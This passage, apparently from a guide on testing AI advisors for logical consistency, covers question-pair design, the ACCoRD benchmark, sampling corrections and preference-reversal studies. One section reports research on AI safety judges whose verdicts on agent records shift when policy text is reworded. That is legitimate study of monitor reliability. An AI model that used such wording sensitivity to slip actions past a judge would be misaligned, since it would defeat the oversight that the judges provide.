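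Pair 1 is sound under the assumptions set out earlier for equal baselines. Each question asks for both the percentage and the number because the evaluator needs both to work out the baseline. The word "Suppose" makes clear that somebody is imposing the measure, so the advisor shouldn't treat the decision as evidence about the river.

Pair 2 depends on the words "at least". Without them, an advisor could take "raise the levee by one metre" to mean exactly one metre, and give 0.2 for one metre and 0.5 for two without contradicting itself. If the question says "at least", every vote for at least two metres is also a vote for at least one, so the constraint follows from logic alone.

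Pair 3 is faulty, although it looks the tidiest of the three. Its questions differ by a single word (and a plural), they involve the same people and outcome, and it seems safe to assume that more protection can't mean more deaths. Searching for a counterexample is the step most likely to expose the fault. Only a very large flood can get over a levee two metres higher, and it would be deeper and faster than the smaller flood that could get over a levee one metre higher. An advisor could reasonably expect 10 deaths in the smaller flood and 15 in the larger.

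A reviewer can confirm this with the formula for expected deaths, D = p × n × f. The constraint for more and less of a measure applies to D, but these questions cover only n × f, the deaths if a flood overtops the levee. They omit p, the chance of overtopping, which a levee is meant to reduce. If that chance over ten years is 0.1 with one extra metre and 0.05 with two, expected deaths are 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.05 × 15 = 0.75. The higher levee is still safer, even though a flood that overtops it kills more people. The evaluator could repair the pair by asking for expected deaths over ten years in both questions.

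If nobody had noticed the mistake, the pair would have done worse than add noise, because an advisor that understood floods would have failed it and one that applied the rule "bigger levee, fewer deaths" without thinking would have passed. *Measuring what Matters* also recommends an error analysis, which could reveal this kind of mistake. If the strongest models fail a pair but give sensible reasons for their answers, the evaluator should suspect that the pair is flawed.

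### ACCoRD

Cooper and colleagues at Redwood Research and Anthropic followed a similar procedure on a much larger scale to build ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains). (An older, unrelated benchmark called ACCORD, by Roewer-Després, Feng and colleagues (2024), tests commonsense reasoning.) The team calls a question conceptual if it has little empirical evidence and no answer that anyone can practically verify, so that people have to rely on argument. Every ACCoRD item asks for either numeric probabilities or an ordering of preferences, and the score depends on whether the answers are logically consistent with one another.

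Models generated the constraints, close to 14,000 in 18 types, and the team ran them through an automated checker. People then checked and approved 567, about 4%, and only those count towards a model's score in the team's index. Many of the other 96% may never have had a human reviewer, so the team didn't necessarily reject them.

ACCoRD scores are scaled so that 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to perfect consistency. Without some such adjustment, a model that guessed at random would score respectably on any constraint that is easy to satisfy by luck. The best models were still well below the ceiling in the August 2026 announcement. The team was "very uncertain" when models would reach it, but loosely expected LMCA, its benchmark of rated arguments, to start saturating in about a year.

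ACCoRD makes up 20% of the team's Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60%, and DTBench, a set of decision theory questions, makes up the other 20%. As of 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Opus 5 had the highest index score, at 73.6 ± 2.1. Most of that score comes from judging arguments, so it is weak evidence of how consistent Opus 5 is. Index scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

The team estimates that the best possible index score is around 91. It expects a perfect judge of arguments to get only about 85 on LMCA, because the human ratings are noisy, and perfect answers on the other two benchmarks to get about 100, so the weighted sum is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. A ceiling of 100 for ACCoRD assumes that all the approved constraints are valid. There is good reason to score only the 567, because if a few constraints were invalid, like the town's third pair, a perfectly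 coherent model would score below 100, and a model could reach 100 only by sharing the reviewers' mistakes.

Refusals complicate the results for two models. GPT-4 refused to answer 18% of the ACCoRD items fully, so its score covers only part of the benchmark. Whenever Claude Fable 5 refused a question anywhere in the index, the team used Opus 5 instead. This is reasonable for a multiple-choice test, but a consistency item links several answers. If Fable 5 answered one part of an item and Opus 5 another, the item compared the beliefs of two models.

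ACCoRD is therefore better evidence about the method than about flood advice. Its team describes it as a test of logical consistency on conceptual issues, where strict constraints are enough. It doesn't show whether a model that respects P(A) ≥ P(A and B) would also make the same assumptions about a river when asked about levees as when asked about sirens.

### Control pairs

If the advisor's implied baselines for the levee and the sirens agree, it may have a single view of the river, or it may give the same figures in reply to any question about floods. If the baselines disagree, it may have changed its assumptions about the river, or it may be reacting to a trivial feature of the wording. An evaluator can distinguish these cases with *control pairs*, in which the correct relation between the two answers is known in advance.

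There are two kinds of control pair. In the first, the evaluator rewords a question without changing its meaning, and the answer should stay the same. For example, "raises its levee by one metre" could become "builds its levee one metre higher". In the second, the evaluator changes a detail that matters, and the answer should move in a known direction. For example, if the flood area has 2,000 residents instead of 1,000 and nothing else changes, the number of deaths prevented should double and the percentage reduction should stay the same.

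In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran both kinds of control on AI models that act as safety judges. Each judge reads a record of what an AI agent did and a written safety policy, which here means a set of rules for the agent, not a government measure. It then returns a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". Weng and colleagues kept each record the same and changed only the policy text.

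For the rewrites that should make no difference, they used a model that wasn't one of the judges. It rearranged the grammar, or swapped words for others of equal force ("must not" became "is prohibited from"), or moved the exceptions from the middle of the rules to a section at the front. Three annotators then compared 500 rewrites, including some meant to change the policy slightly, with the originals on six points:

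- how strong the obligations were
- what the policy covered
- what exceptions it made
- who had to prove what
- which verdict applied by default
- how much risk it tolerated

A rewrite counted as equivalent only if all three annotators agreed that all six points were unchanged. Of the rewrites meant to be equivalent, 97% passed on the first attempt, and the model rewrote the rest until they passed.

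Judges sometimes change their verdict even when the prompt is identical, so Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which verdicts differed between runs from the rate at which rewrites changed them. This correction made a large difference for GPT-5.4-mini, which changed its verdict on about 8% of equivalent rewrites and 6.8% of identical repeats. The excess of 1.1 percentage points was not statistically significant. For the three other small models, the excess ranged from 3.5 to 7.6 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 was most sensitive to where the exceptions appeared (9.1 points), and Gemini-3-Flash to the grammar (10.4 points).

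For the changes that should matter, the judges received a strict and a lenient version of the same policy. For example, "any violation" became "clear and significant violations". Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Of the 516 changes across five judges, all but one went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should. This half of the test is necessary because a judge that ignored the policy would score perfectly on the equivalent rewrites.

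For every judge in Weng and colleagues' study, the lenient policy changed at least three times as many verdicts as any of the equivalent rewrites did. These figures don't support their conclusion that the judges respond to meaningful changes and meaningless rewrites with "comparable strength". Still, wording alone had an effect of nine or ten points. If an advisor were that sensitive to wording, an evaluator who compared hundreds of its answers would find many contradictions caused by wording rather than by anything about floods.

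The study also uses human labels to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. Equivalent rewrites of clear cases, where a change is hardest to excuse, accounted for between 18% and 43% of all verdict changes. Weng and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound, since moving an exception to the front may make a different rule stand out. Their overall score for each judge, from 0 to 1, accounts for this share. GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model, scored only 0.54, and the entire deduction came from its 31% share of such changes.

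That seems too harsh. The share includes verdict changes that would have occurred if the questions had simply been repeated, and GPT-5.6-sol changed its verdict no more often on equivalent rewrites than on repeats. The 31% may just be random variation that happened to fall on clear cases. An evaluator who uses the method for policy advice should subtract the repeat rate from this share as well.

When Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a differently structured safety policy, the ranking of the judges changed. GPT-5.4-mini went from the smallest excess among the four small models to the largest. Control pairs should therefore come from the same subject as the pairs they support. An advisor may answer consistently when questions about income tax are reworded but not when questions about floods are.

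For the town, reviewers could certify a rewrite on six points of their own: the measure, the outcome, the people, the period, the comparison policy and the form of the answer. Some rewrites will still be hard to classify. The "creator bias" test in *epistemic-bench* attributes one statement to different AI companies or to a neutral body and requires the model's rating to stay the same. One sample question attributes to Anthropic the statement that AI labs should be allowed to certify the safety of their own models without mandatory external audits. If the question is only whether the statement is correct, the name shouldn't matter much. But a company has an interest in avoiding audits, which raises the same doubt as AlgorithmWatch's test with the argument for nuclear power. The relation between the questions in a control pair should be undisputed, so an evaluator would do better to ask about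 the proposal without attributing it to anyone.

### Templates, models and experts compared

The three ways of writing pairs fail in different places.

| | Templates | Model-written pairs | Expert-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low once somebody has written the template | Low for drafting, high for human approval | High for every pair |
| Coverage | Many pairs, few kinds of question | Many pairs on many subjects | Few pairs, including unusual ones |
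| Likely error | One bad rule spoils every pair built on it | Unintended differences, and constraints that only sound right | Assumptions that the experts share |

The main advantage of templates is that they can be reused. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compares a model's direct estimate for a pair of offers with the sum of its estimates along a path of intermediate steps. Anyone can repeat this audit with new items and prices without changing the arithmetic. The town could likewise replace sirens with text messages and keep the rest of the question pair. But templates can only produce questions that their substitutions and source material allow. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* restricts its examples to substitutions of a single token (a word or piece of a word). *LogiConBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, BeliefBank, that draws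 its constraints from a commonsense knowledge base, which is unlikely to contain much about levees.

Models offer more variety, but their writing can differ systematically from that of people. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team behind ACCoRD met this problem in the argument dataset that became LMCA. The model-written arguments were disproportionately weak, while the researchers' own long arguments were almost always strong. Raters weren't shown where an argument came from, but it was often obvious, so a model could score well by recognising the author's style. The same could happen with question pairs if an evaluator had a model write the test pairs but wrote the control pairs by hand. A difference in results might then reflect the style of the questions.

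To decide where to spend their own time, the researchers also had models write a large number of arguments, asked their best AI judges to rate them, and picked from those on which the judges disagreed most. An evaluator could likewise send human reviewers the question pairs on which the checkers disagree most. Adding a random sample of the pairs on which the checkers agree would be wise, because reviewers would otherwise never see a fault that every checker missed.

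Expert-written questions can be very reliable. DTBench has 537 handcrafted questions, most of them original work by one decision theorist, and 407 have objectively correct answers. According to Epoch AI, a second expert independently checked every answer, and the benchmark's creators believe a perfect or near-perfect score is possible. Experts are less dependable when a question requires judgment. In the argument dataset, raters with very different scores discussed their disagreement, and a rater could then add a revised rating if the other had pointed out something they had missed, with the original rating kept on record. A similar record for question pairs would show which constraints reviewers disputed before agreeing on them.

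The researchers took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short argument. If approving a consistency constraint takes as long, the 567 in ACCoRD's scored set would take roughly 47 to 142 hours, and all 14,000 would take 1,170 to 3,500 hours. The builders of a general benchmark therefore have little choice but to let models do most of the writing and check only a sample. The town needs perhaps forty pairs about one river, which a flood engineer with a good template could write and check in a few days.

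## Collecting answers and ruling out random variation and wording effects

Once the town has forty approved question pairs, the evaluator has to decide how many conversations to use, how many times to ask each question, what order to ask them in, and what form the advisor's answers should take. These choices can change more verdicts than rewriting the question does. If the evaluator ignores them, a difference between the answers about the levee and the sirens is only weak evidence about what the advisor assumes about the river.

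### Separate sessions or one conversation

The evaluator asks the two questions in a pair in separate conversations and has to switch off any feature that carries memories between them. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) compares this arrangement with two others, in which models rated outcomes one after another in a conversation that contained their earlier ratings, or all at once in a numbered list. According to the paper, the list changes the form of the answer as well as the context, and the format alone could lead a model to spread its ratings across the scale. If an advisor scores the levee 7 and the sirens 6 in separate prompts but 9 and 4 in a list, the list format may have caused some of the increase in the gap.

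In a conversation, a model's advice can depend on how the user's points are ordered and split across messages. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations in which a user asked one of four models for advice on a moral dilemma and raised one point for an action and one against it. When both points came in the same message, their order made no significant difference. When they came in successive messages, the models leaned towards whichever came last. Swapping the order of these messages reversed the recommendation for or against the action in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the points across two messages instead of one reversed it in 10–24%.

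Tennant and colleagues didn't repeat identical conversations, so some of those reversals might have happened anyway. The consistent lean towards the later point is harder to attribute to chance. An evaluator who asked about the levee and then the sirens in one conversation could easily mistake this kind of effect for a view about floods.

### Why options look different side by side

Psychologists studied the same choice with people long before anyone could put it to a model. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students what salary they would offer a programmer who had to use a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average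 offers:

| | Students who saw both candidates | Students who saw only one |
|---|---|---|
| 70 programs, average of 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 programs, average of 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. The students knew that 4.9 was an excellent grade average, but they had little idea whether 70 programs was a lot until they saw a candidate with 10. So grades mattered most when students saw one candidate, and experience counted for more when they saw both.

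In an example from the review by Hsee and colleagues, participants compared two congressional candidates and preferred the one who would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction over the one who would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. When they rated the candidates separately, the one with the clean record did better. "Prevents one death in ten years" is probably as hard to evaluate on its own as "creates 5,000 jobs", so a verdict on the sirens alone might depend on something easier to judge, such as the noise.

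When people evaluate options separately, they can value an option less because it includes something extra. Hsee (1998) found that people judging one set of dinnerware at a time rated 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The preference reversed when people saw the two sets together. An advisor asked about each option separately might similarly score a levee without sirens above the same levee with a siren network in which a few sirens don't work. This would violate the constraint comparing more of a measure with less of it.

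Comparisons between different kinds of harm are harder still. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, point out that people call an eagle large and a cabin small without believing that eagles are bigger than cabins. They silently compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. Sunstein and colleagues argue that people judge wrongdoing the same way, comparing a fraud with other frauds and an injury with other injuries.

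To test this, they asked 1,035 jury-eligible people in Texas to consider pairs of legal cases, one about a physical injury and one about a financial loss, as well as pairs of public causes. For the injury cases, the typical award of punitive damages was $1 million when people considered the case alone and $2.25 million when they compared it with a financial case. Awards in the financial cases didn't change significantly. A dollar is supposed to mean the same in every case, so a convention of language can't explain this shift as it does in the eagle example.

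In the town, the advisor's "strong support" for the levee and "a minor help" for the sirens might be consistent if it compared the levee with other building works and the sirens with other emergency measures. In the same way, we may call an eagle large and a cabin small even though the cabin is bigger. Estimates of deaths prevented don't depend on what each measure is compared with, which is a good reason to build the test on them.

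Sunstein and colleagues describe another difficulty, which they call the translation problem. People who agree about how bad two acts are may still choose different sums of money to express that judgment, much as one person might rate two sounds 10 and 2 while another rates them 40 and 8. Researchers often prevent this in laboratory experiments by assigning a number to one reference sound. An evaluator who needs verdicts as well as estimates could do the same by telling the advisor, in both conversations, to rate a familiar policy measure as a 5.

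Hsee and colleagues also describe an experiment in which background information removed a reversal. When students judged CD players separately without knowing what a good sound-distortion rating was, they offered $212 for the player with better sound and $256 for the one that held more discs. When told the range of distortion ratings on the market, they offered $222 and $177. Students who saw both players also offered more for the one with better sound. The town could therefore keep its conversations separate and include the same background in each, such as the range of reductions in deaths that flood measures usually achieve. It should still leave out the size of its own flood risk.

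This is another reason not to show the advisor both questions at once in the main test, since its verdicts would reflect a comparison that neither office would have made. The choice of comparison also gives the evaluator a lot of influence. Sunstein and colleagues reject showing juries comparison cases partly because a lawyer could pick cases that push the award up or down. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a related check for models, which tests whether the preference between A and B reverses when the third option changes from C to D. An evaluator who compares several measures should keep the same list throughout.

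A joint question is more useful after the separate ones. Sunstein and colleagues test coherence by asking whether judgments that seem sensible separately still make sense together, and they believe most people trust a judgment more when it is based on more cases. If the separate answers conflict, the evaluator can show the advisor both questions in a third conversation and see which of the original estimates it abandons. Separate evaluations are easier to collect from models than from people. Hsee and colleagues note that someone who judges options one after another may remember the earlier ones, so purely separate evaluations require separate groups of people. A model without stored memories can provide them in separate conversations.

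### Order, form of answer and refusals

When a question lists several options, the advisor may favour one because of its place in the list. The usual remedy is to ask again with the order swapped. *From Weights to Words* (2026) does this for every pair of options and keeps only the judgments that stay the same. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a single score so that the gap between two scores predicts how often one option is preferred to the other. This is a sensible way to score options, but it is poorly suited to finding contradictions because single scores always form a transitive ranking. If the advisor preferred the levee to sirens, sirens to leaflets and leaflets to the levee, the scores would not show the cycle.

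Averaging over the two orders can also mislead, a problem that *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) examines. If an advisor always picks whichever measure comes first, and each order is used half the time, it picks the levee in 50% of its answers and looks undecided, although its choices are predictable. Reporting the two orders separately would reveal the order effect. The same paper treats the language of the prompt as another condition to record. When its dilemmas were in English instead of the original language, the models' choice shares moved by about 20 percentage points on average, and each model's majority choice flipped on two to six of the 18 dilemmas.

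The form of the answer can matter even more. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models normally had to state who was at fault and then explain. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of the verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, changed 22.5%. When the models received only the story and could reply as they liked, 55% of the verdicts changed.

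The last figure probably overstates the change. Another model sorted the free replies into the five possible verdicts, and when two people did the same for a sample, they agreed on only 66% of the replies. A fifth of the free replies to unaltered stories blamed nobody in particular or gave advice without a verdict. Human readers and a judge model can agree better when the scale is clearer. Tennant and colleagues had a model rate free-text advice on a nine-point scale from "definitely do not do it" to "definitely do it", and its ratings exactly matched human ratings in 86% of a sample.

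For the town, the simplest solution is to let the advisor reason in ordinary prose and then give the two numbers the constraint needs, in the same format for both measures. But a fixed format can also keep the advisor from expressing legitimate doubt, because an advisor that must give a number will usually give one, even if it has no view about the river. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, 21% of free replies gave no verdict, compared with at most 2% of replies when the instructions required the explanation first or were in the system prompt.

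It is therefore better to permit "cannot estimate" as an answer and count how often it occurs. If an advisor refuses mainly where it is unsure, dropping refusals without reporting them could make it look more consistent than it is. Suppose the advisor answers 90 of 100 pairs and violates the constraint in 18 of them. The violation rate is 20% of the answered pairs, but it could be from 18% to 28% of all 100, depending on how the advisor would have answered the other 10.

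### How many repeats, and how to correct for chance

An advisor's answers vary even with everything else fixed. Because of this, asking each question several times, averaging the answers, and squaring the difference between the averages overestimates the inconsistency. Caspar Oesterheld, one of the researchers behind ACCoRD, explains that two averages almost never coincide exactly, so the squared difference is nearly always positive, even when the advisor's long-run averages are identical.

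To derive the size of the overestimate, let X be the advisor's answer to one question and Y its answer to the other, and suppose we collect n answers to each.

1. The difference between the two sample averages has the right mean, E[X] − E[Y].
2. The answers come from separate conversations, so they are independent, and the variance of that difference is (Var X + Var Y)/n.
3. The average square of any random quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance. The naive squared difference is therefore too large, on average, by (Var X + Var Y)/n.

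Subtracting that amount gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is neither too high nor too low on average:

estimate = (difference between the sample averages)² − (Var X + Var Y)/n

Suppose an evaluator uses two wordings to ask for the probability that most residents would leave after a warning, and collects n = 10 answers to each. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, and both variances are 0.04. The naive squared difference is 0.1² = 0.01. Chance alone would produce a squared difference of (0.04 + 0.04)/10 = 0.008 on average, which is four-fifths of the apparent inconsistency. Subtracting this correction leaves 0.002.

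With 40 answers to each wording and the same averages, the correction would be 0.002 and the estimate 0.008. Oesterheld used 20 to 40 samples per wording, with more for models whose answers varied more. The variances also have to be estimated, and two answers to each question are enough for an unbiased estimate.

The estimate can be negative, although a squared difference can't. If the averages had been 0.55 and 0.50 with n = 10, the estimate would have been 0.0025 − 0.008 = −0.0055. The evaluator should keep negative values when averaging over the forty pairs, since rounding them up to zero would bring the overestimate back. Oesterheld uses the squared difference instead of the more natural absolute difference because he is fairly sure that no unbiased estimate of the absolute difference exists.

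The formula works for any constraint that requires two quantities to be equal. This includes implied baselines, if the evaluator calculates one from each answer. If the constraint is that one answer must not exceed another, the evaluator can instead check whether the averages violate it by more than chance would explain.

Each question still needs to be repeated when the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks words, is set to zero. At zero, the model usually gives the same answer every time, which hides how close it was to giving another. Officials using an ordinary chatbot also won't get that setting.

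### Correcting for an advisor that always says the same thing

An advisor that scored every measure 0.5 would have no inconsistency by this estimate. Oesterheld, who was testing whether more consistent models also judge arguments better, saw that some of his randomly generated prompts might look consistent because they produced uniformly low ratings. He therefore divides the estimate by the variance of the model's scores across the whole dataset. The resulting ratio compares how much scores differ between equivalent texts with how much they differ between texts in general.

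Suppose two advisors both have an average squared difference of 0.002 between rewordings. The first advisor's scores cover most of the scale and have a variance of 0.05 across all questions, so its ratio of squared difference to variance is 0.04. The second advisor's scores stay close to 0.5 and have a variance of 0.001, so its ratio is 2. The squared difference between two unrelated scores averages twice the variance, so a ratio of 2 means that rewording a question changes the second advisor's score about as much as switching to a different question.

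Oesterheld acknowledges that a model could exploit the division by increasing its variance without making consistency any harder. For example, it could give many scores of 0 and 1. An advisor that scored everything made of concrete 1 and everything else 0 would have a large variance and seldom change a score after rewording, so its ratio would be excellent. Publishing the undivided estimate and the spread of scores next to the ratio would make this easy to spot.

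### Choices, prices and reasoning effort

A 2026 experiment shows how much of a measured inconsistency can come from chance and from the form of the question. It used pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a larger prize, such as an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose the safer gamble but put a higher selling price on the riskier one.

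The experimenter tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 on 28 such pairs and eight control pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. Each test used three separate calls, one for the choice and one for each price. The experimenter repeated each test ten times for every combination of three prompt formats and two reasoning settings, the lowest and the highest, for a total of 25,920 calls. Nine answers were unreadable, and no model refused outright.

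Let c be the share of answers that choose the safer gamble and q the probability that the model prices the safer gamble higher, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is the chance that a randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices disagree:

inconsistency = c × (1 − q) + (1 − c) × q

If a model chooses the safer gamble in eight answers out of ten, then c = 0.8. If it prices that gamble higher 30% of the time and ties 10% of the time, then q = 0.35, counting each tie as half. The disagreement rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. Some of this disagreement could come from pairing answers that vary independently. No pairing could reduce it below the gap between the shares, |c − q| = 0.45, which the experimenter reports as a lower bound.

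In the main prompt format, the inconsistency rate was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. A model that chose and priced at random would score 50%, so the lower bound is more informative. It fell much less, from 34.2% to 27.1%, which means that more than half of the improvement in the overall rate came from the part that random variation could explain. The models were also rarely inconsistent on the control pairs, which suggests that they could compare gambles well enough when they didn't have to weigh a higher probability against a larger prize.

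Even the lower bound may be somewhat too high, because it uses the absolute difference between two shares estimated from few answers, which chance inflates just as it inflates Oesterheld's naive square. The direction of the disagreements helps distinguish chance from a systematic effect. At the highest settings, models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 25.4% of comparisons, and did the reverse in 5.3%. Random errors in the two shares tend to cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other, so the 20.1-point difference is strong evidence of a systematic reversal like the one seen in humans.

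The cause of preference reversal is less clear. Asking for a price may draw attention to the prize, since both are sums of money. But the choice question showed both gambles, while each pricing question showed only one, so the experiment changed both the form of the answer and whether the gambles appeared together. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* separated these two changes in experiments with people. Those who evaluated the gambles separately preferred the riskier ones both when choosing and when pricing, so at least some reversals may depend more on seeing the options together than on the form of the answer. If the town's evaluator asked "Levee or sirens?" in one conversation and asked what each was worth to the town in separate conversations, the answers might conflict only because of how the questions were asked.

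More reasoning helped every model in the experiment, Anthropic's the most and OpenAI's the least, but officials may not use the higher setting. More reasoning also doesn't remove the effects of format. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models, changes to the instructions still altered 19.4% of the models' verdicts. The evaluator should test the advisor at the setting the town's offices have, and treat a second run at the highest setting as a separate result.

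### Sampling and rewording in a simulated military crisis

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) directly compared variation from chance with variation from wording. The researchers asked five models, all long superseded, to write free-form advice for a US president in a fictional confrontation with China over Taiwan. For each simulation, they collected 20 replies to the same prompt at a temperature of 1.0 and compared every pair.

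Their inconsistency score is one minus BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. To calibrate it, they altered ordinary answers. Swapping in synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences produced 0.17, and changing the meaning produced 0.37. They therefore took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two texts differ in substance. All five models scored well above 0.25.

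The study's abstract reports that equivalent rewordings can cause more inconsistency than sampling does, but the detailed results are more qualified. With temperature at zero, so that only the prompt varied, pure rewording caused about as much inconsistency as sampling at 0.2, and less for GPT-4. Sampling at 1.0, the default for these models, caused much more. Larger changes to the prompt caused as much inconsistency as sampling at about 0.6 to 0.8 for most models, but those prompts described different crises, gave the model a different role or put a different country in charge. Shrivastava and colleagues expected the same decisions in all of them, which is debatable. Rewording can therefore cause more inconsistency than sampling when the temperature is low, but this study doesn't show that it usually does.

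A high score doesn't necessarily indicate a contradiction, either. One pair of GPT-4 replies scored 0.73, among the highest in the study. Both recommended talks through the United Nations and stronger defences for the same naval task force. One added withdrawing a damaged destroyer, and the other added a hotline and $200 million for defence systems, but a president could do all of these things. It is much clearer when numerical estimates of flood deaths conflict.

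### Using repeats to find fragile verdicts

Repeating a question also helps predict which answers will change when it is reworded. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked each model about 200 of their disputes 15 times. They measured the spread of verdicts across runs 2 to 15 and counted a flip when rewording the dispute changed the verdict from run 1, so that one odd answer could not increase both the apparent spread and the number of flips. The correlation between spread and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3. The abstract gives higher figures, 0.37 to 0.71, but the split-sample figures are safer to rely on. Verdicts flipped roughly twice as often on disputes with a wide spread as on those where the model nearly always gave the same verdict.

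On the full set of 2,939 disputes, trivial edits such as adding a remark about the weather changed 7.5% of verdicts. Telling the same story from another point of view, for example about "the main person" instead of "I", changed 24.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of the changes after trivial edits to the models' normal variation, because 4% to 13% of verdicts, depending on the model, varied across three identical runs. But three runs give a verdict more chances to change than one edit does. In a like-for-like comparison, normal variation would be nearer a third of those figures, so even trivial edits probably had some effect.

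A model may answer a repeated question the same way each time but change its answer when the prompt changes. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96% of disputes, but in the smaller test of formats, moving the instructions into the system prompt changed 39% of its verdicts. The town can use a first round of repeats to decide which questions need more samples, but it still has to reword all of them.

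Suppose the evaluator asks about the levee and the sirens in two wordings each, 20 times per wording, and calculates an implied baseline from each answer. The average baselines are 2.0 and 1.7 deaths for the levee, and 0.4 and 0.6 for the sirens. If the baselines within each wording have a variance of 0.2, the correction for chance is (0.2 + 0.2)/20 = 0.02.

| Comparison | Naive squared difference | After correction |
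|---|---|---|
| Levee, first wording against second | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Sirens, first wording against second | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Levee against sirens, first wording | 2.56 | 2.54 |
| Levee against sirens, second wording | 1.21 | 1.19 |

Wording has a small effect here, but the gap between the two measures is far larger in both wordings. Neither chance nor these changes of wording can explain the gap, though the advisor may still have a good reason for it. Repeating this test for all forty pairs would take 40 × 2 × 2 × 20 = 3,200 calls, about an eighth of the number in the experiment with gambles.

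## Measuring how large a contradiction is

After the correction for chance, the squared gap between the town's two implied baselines was 2.54. That number is hard to interpret because it can't be compared with a contradiction about the council's vote, which involves no deaths, and because the same mistake in a town with ten times the risk would make it a hundred times larger. To say how bad a contradiction is, or to combine the results of forty pairs, the evaluator needs a score that means the same thing for every question.

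### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) looks for contradictions in three areas where people can't easily verify a model's answers: chess, forecasting and law. In the paper's example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

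"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person and scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns shouldn't change that score, and neither should swapping the two sides' positions, playing the only legal move, or playing the move Leela recommends. Across 200,000 rotated or reflected positions, the score moved by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's chance of winning at 68%, then at 0% after Black played the move it had recommended. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

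Fluri and colleagues ran four consistency checks on forecasts by GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both long superseded. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | Example | Score | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Women hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035, or they don't | Distance of the two probabilities' sum from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
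| Paraphrase | One event in four wordings | Highest probability minus lowest | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The men's 100-metre record in five successive years | (1 − rank correlation with the expected order) ÷ 2 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | A party wins the presidency, and wins the popular vote | Square root of the gap between P(A) × P(B given A) and P(B) × P(A given B) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

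Chance explains little of this inconsistency. About 30% of the sets were strong violations when GPT-3.5-turbo answered a question in four different wordings, compared with about 6% when it answered the same wording four times.

Part of the difference between the Bayes' rule and negation percentages comes from the formulas. Because of the square root, a gap of only 0.04 counts as a strong violation of Bayes' rule, while the negation check requires a gap of 0.2. The two percentages therefore don't show which rule GPT-4 had more trouble following. Fluri and colleagues may still be right to take the last row as a sign that more complicated checks will keep finding faults as models improve.

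The third area was law, where one model predicted whether a case before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. When the researchers paraphrased the fact to which the model gave most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. They also had GPT-3.5-turbo decide on bail for 1,560 suspects, and gave it ten variants of each with a better or worse criminal record. For 78 suspects (5%), a worse record led to a more favourable decision or a better record to a harsher one. Most of these changes were to or from "undecided", and only 10 (0.6% of the suspects) were between yes and no. Either percentage is a fair measure of how often the model contradicted itself.

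### A betting loss as a common unit

Paleka and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, wanted one unit for all such checks. They also objected that the earlier negation score gives the same result for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 as for 0.89 and 0.01, since both pairs miss a sum of 1 by 0.1. Their replacement score is the profit that a trader could guarantee, whatever happens, if the model had to accept bets at its stated probabilities. This profit is zero if the probabilities are compatible.

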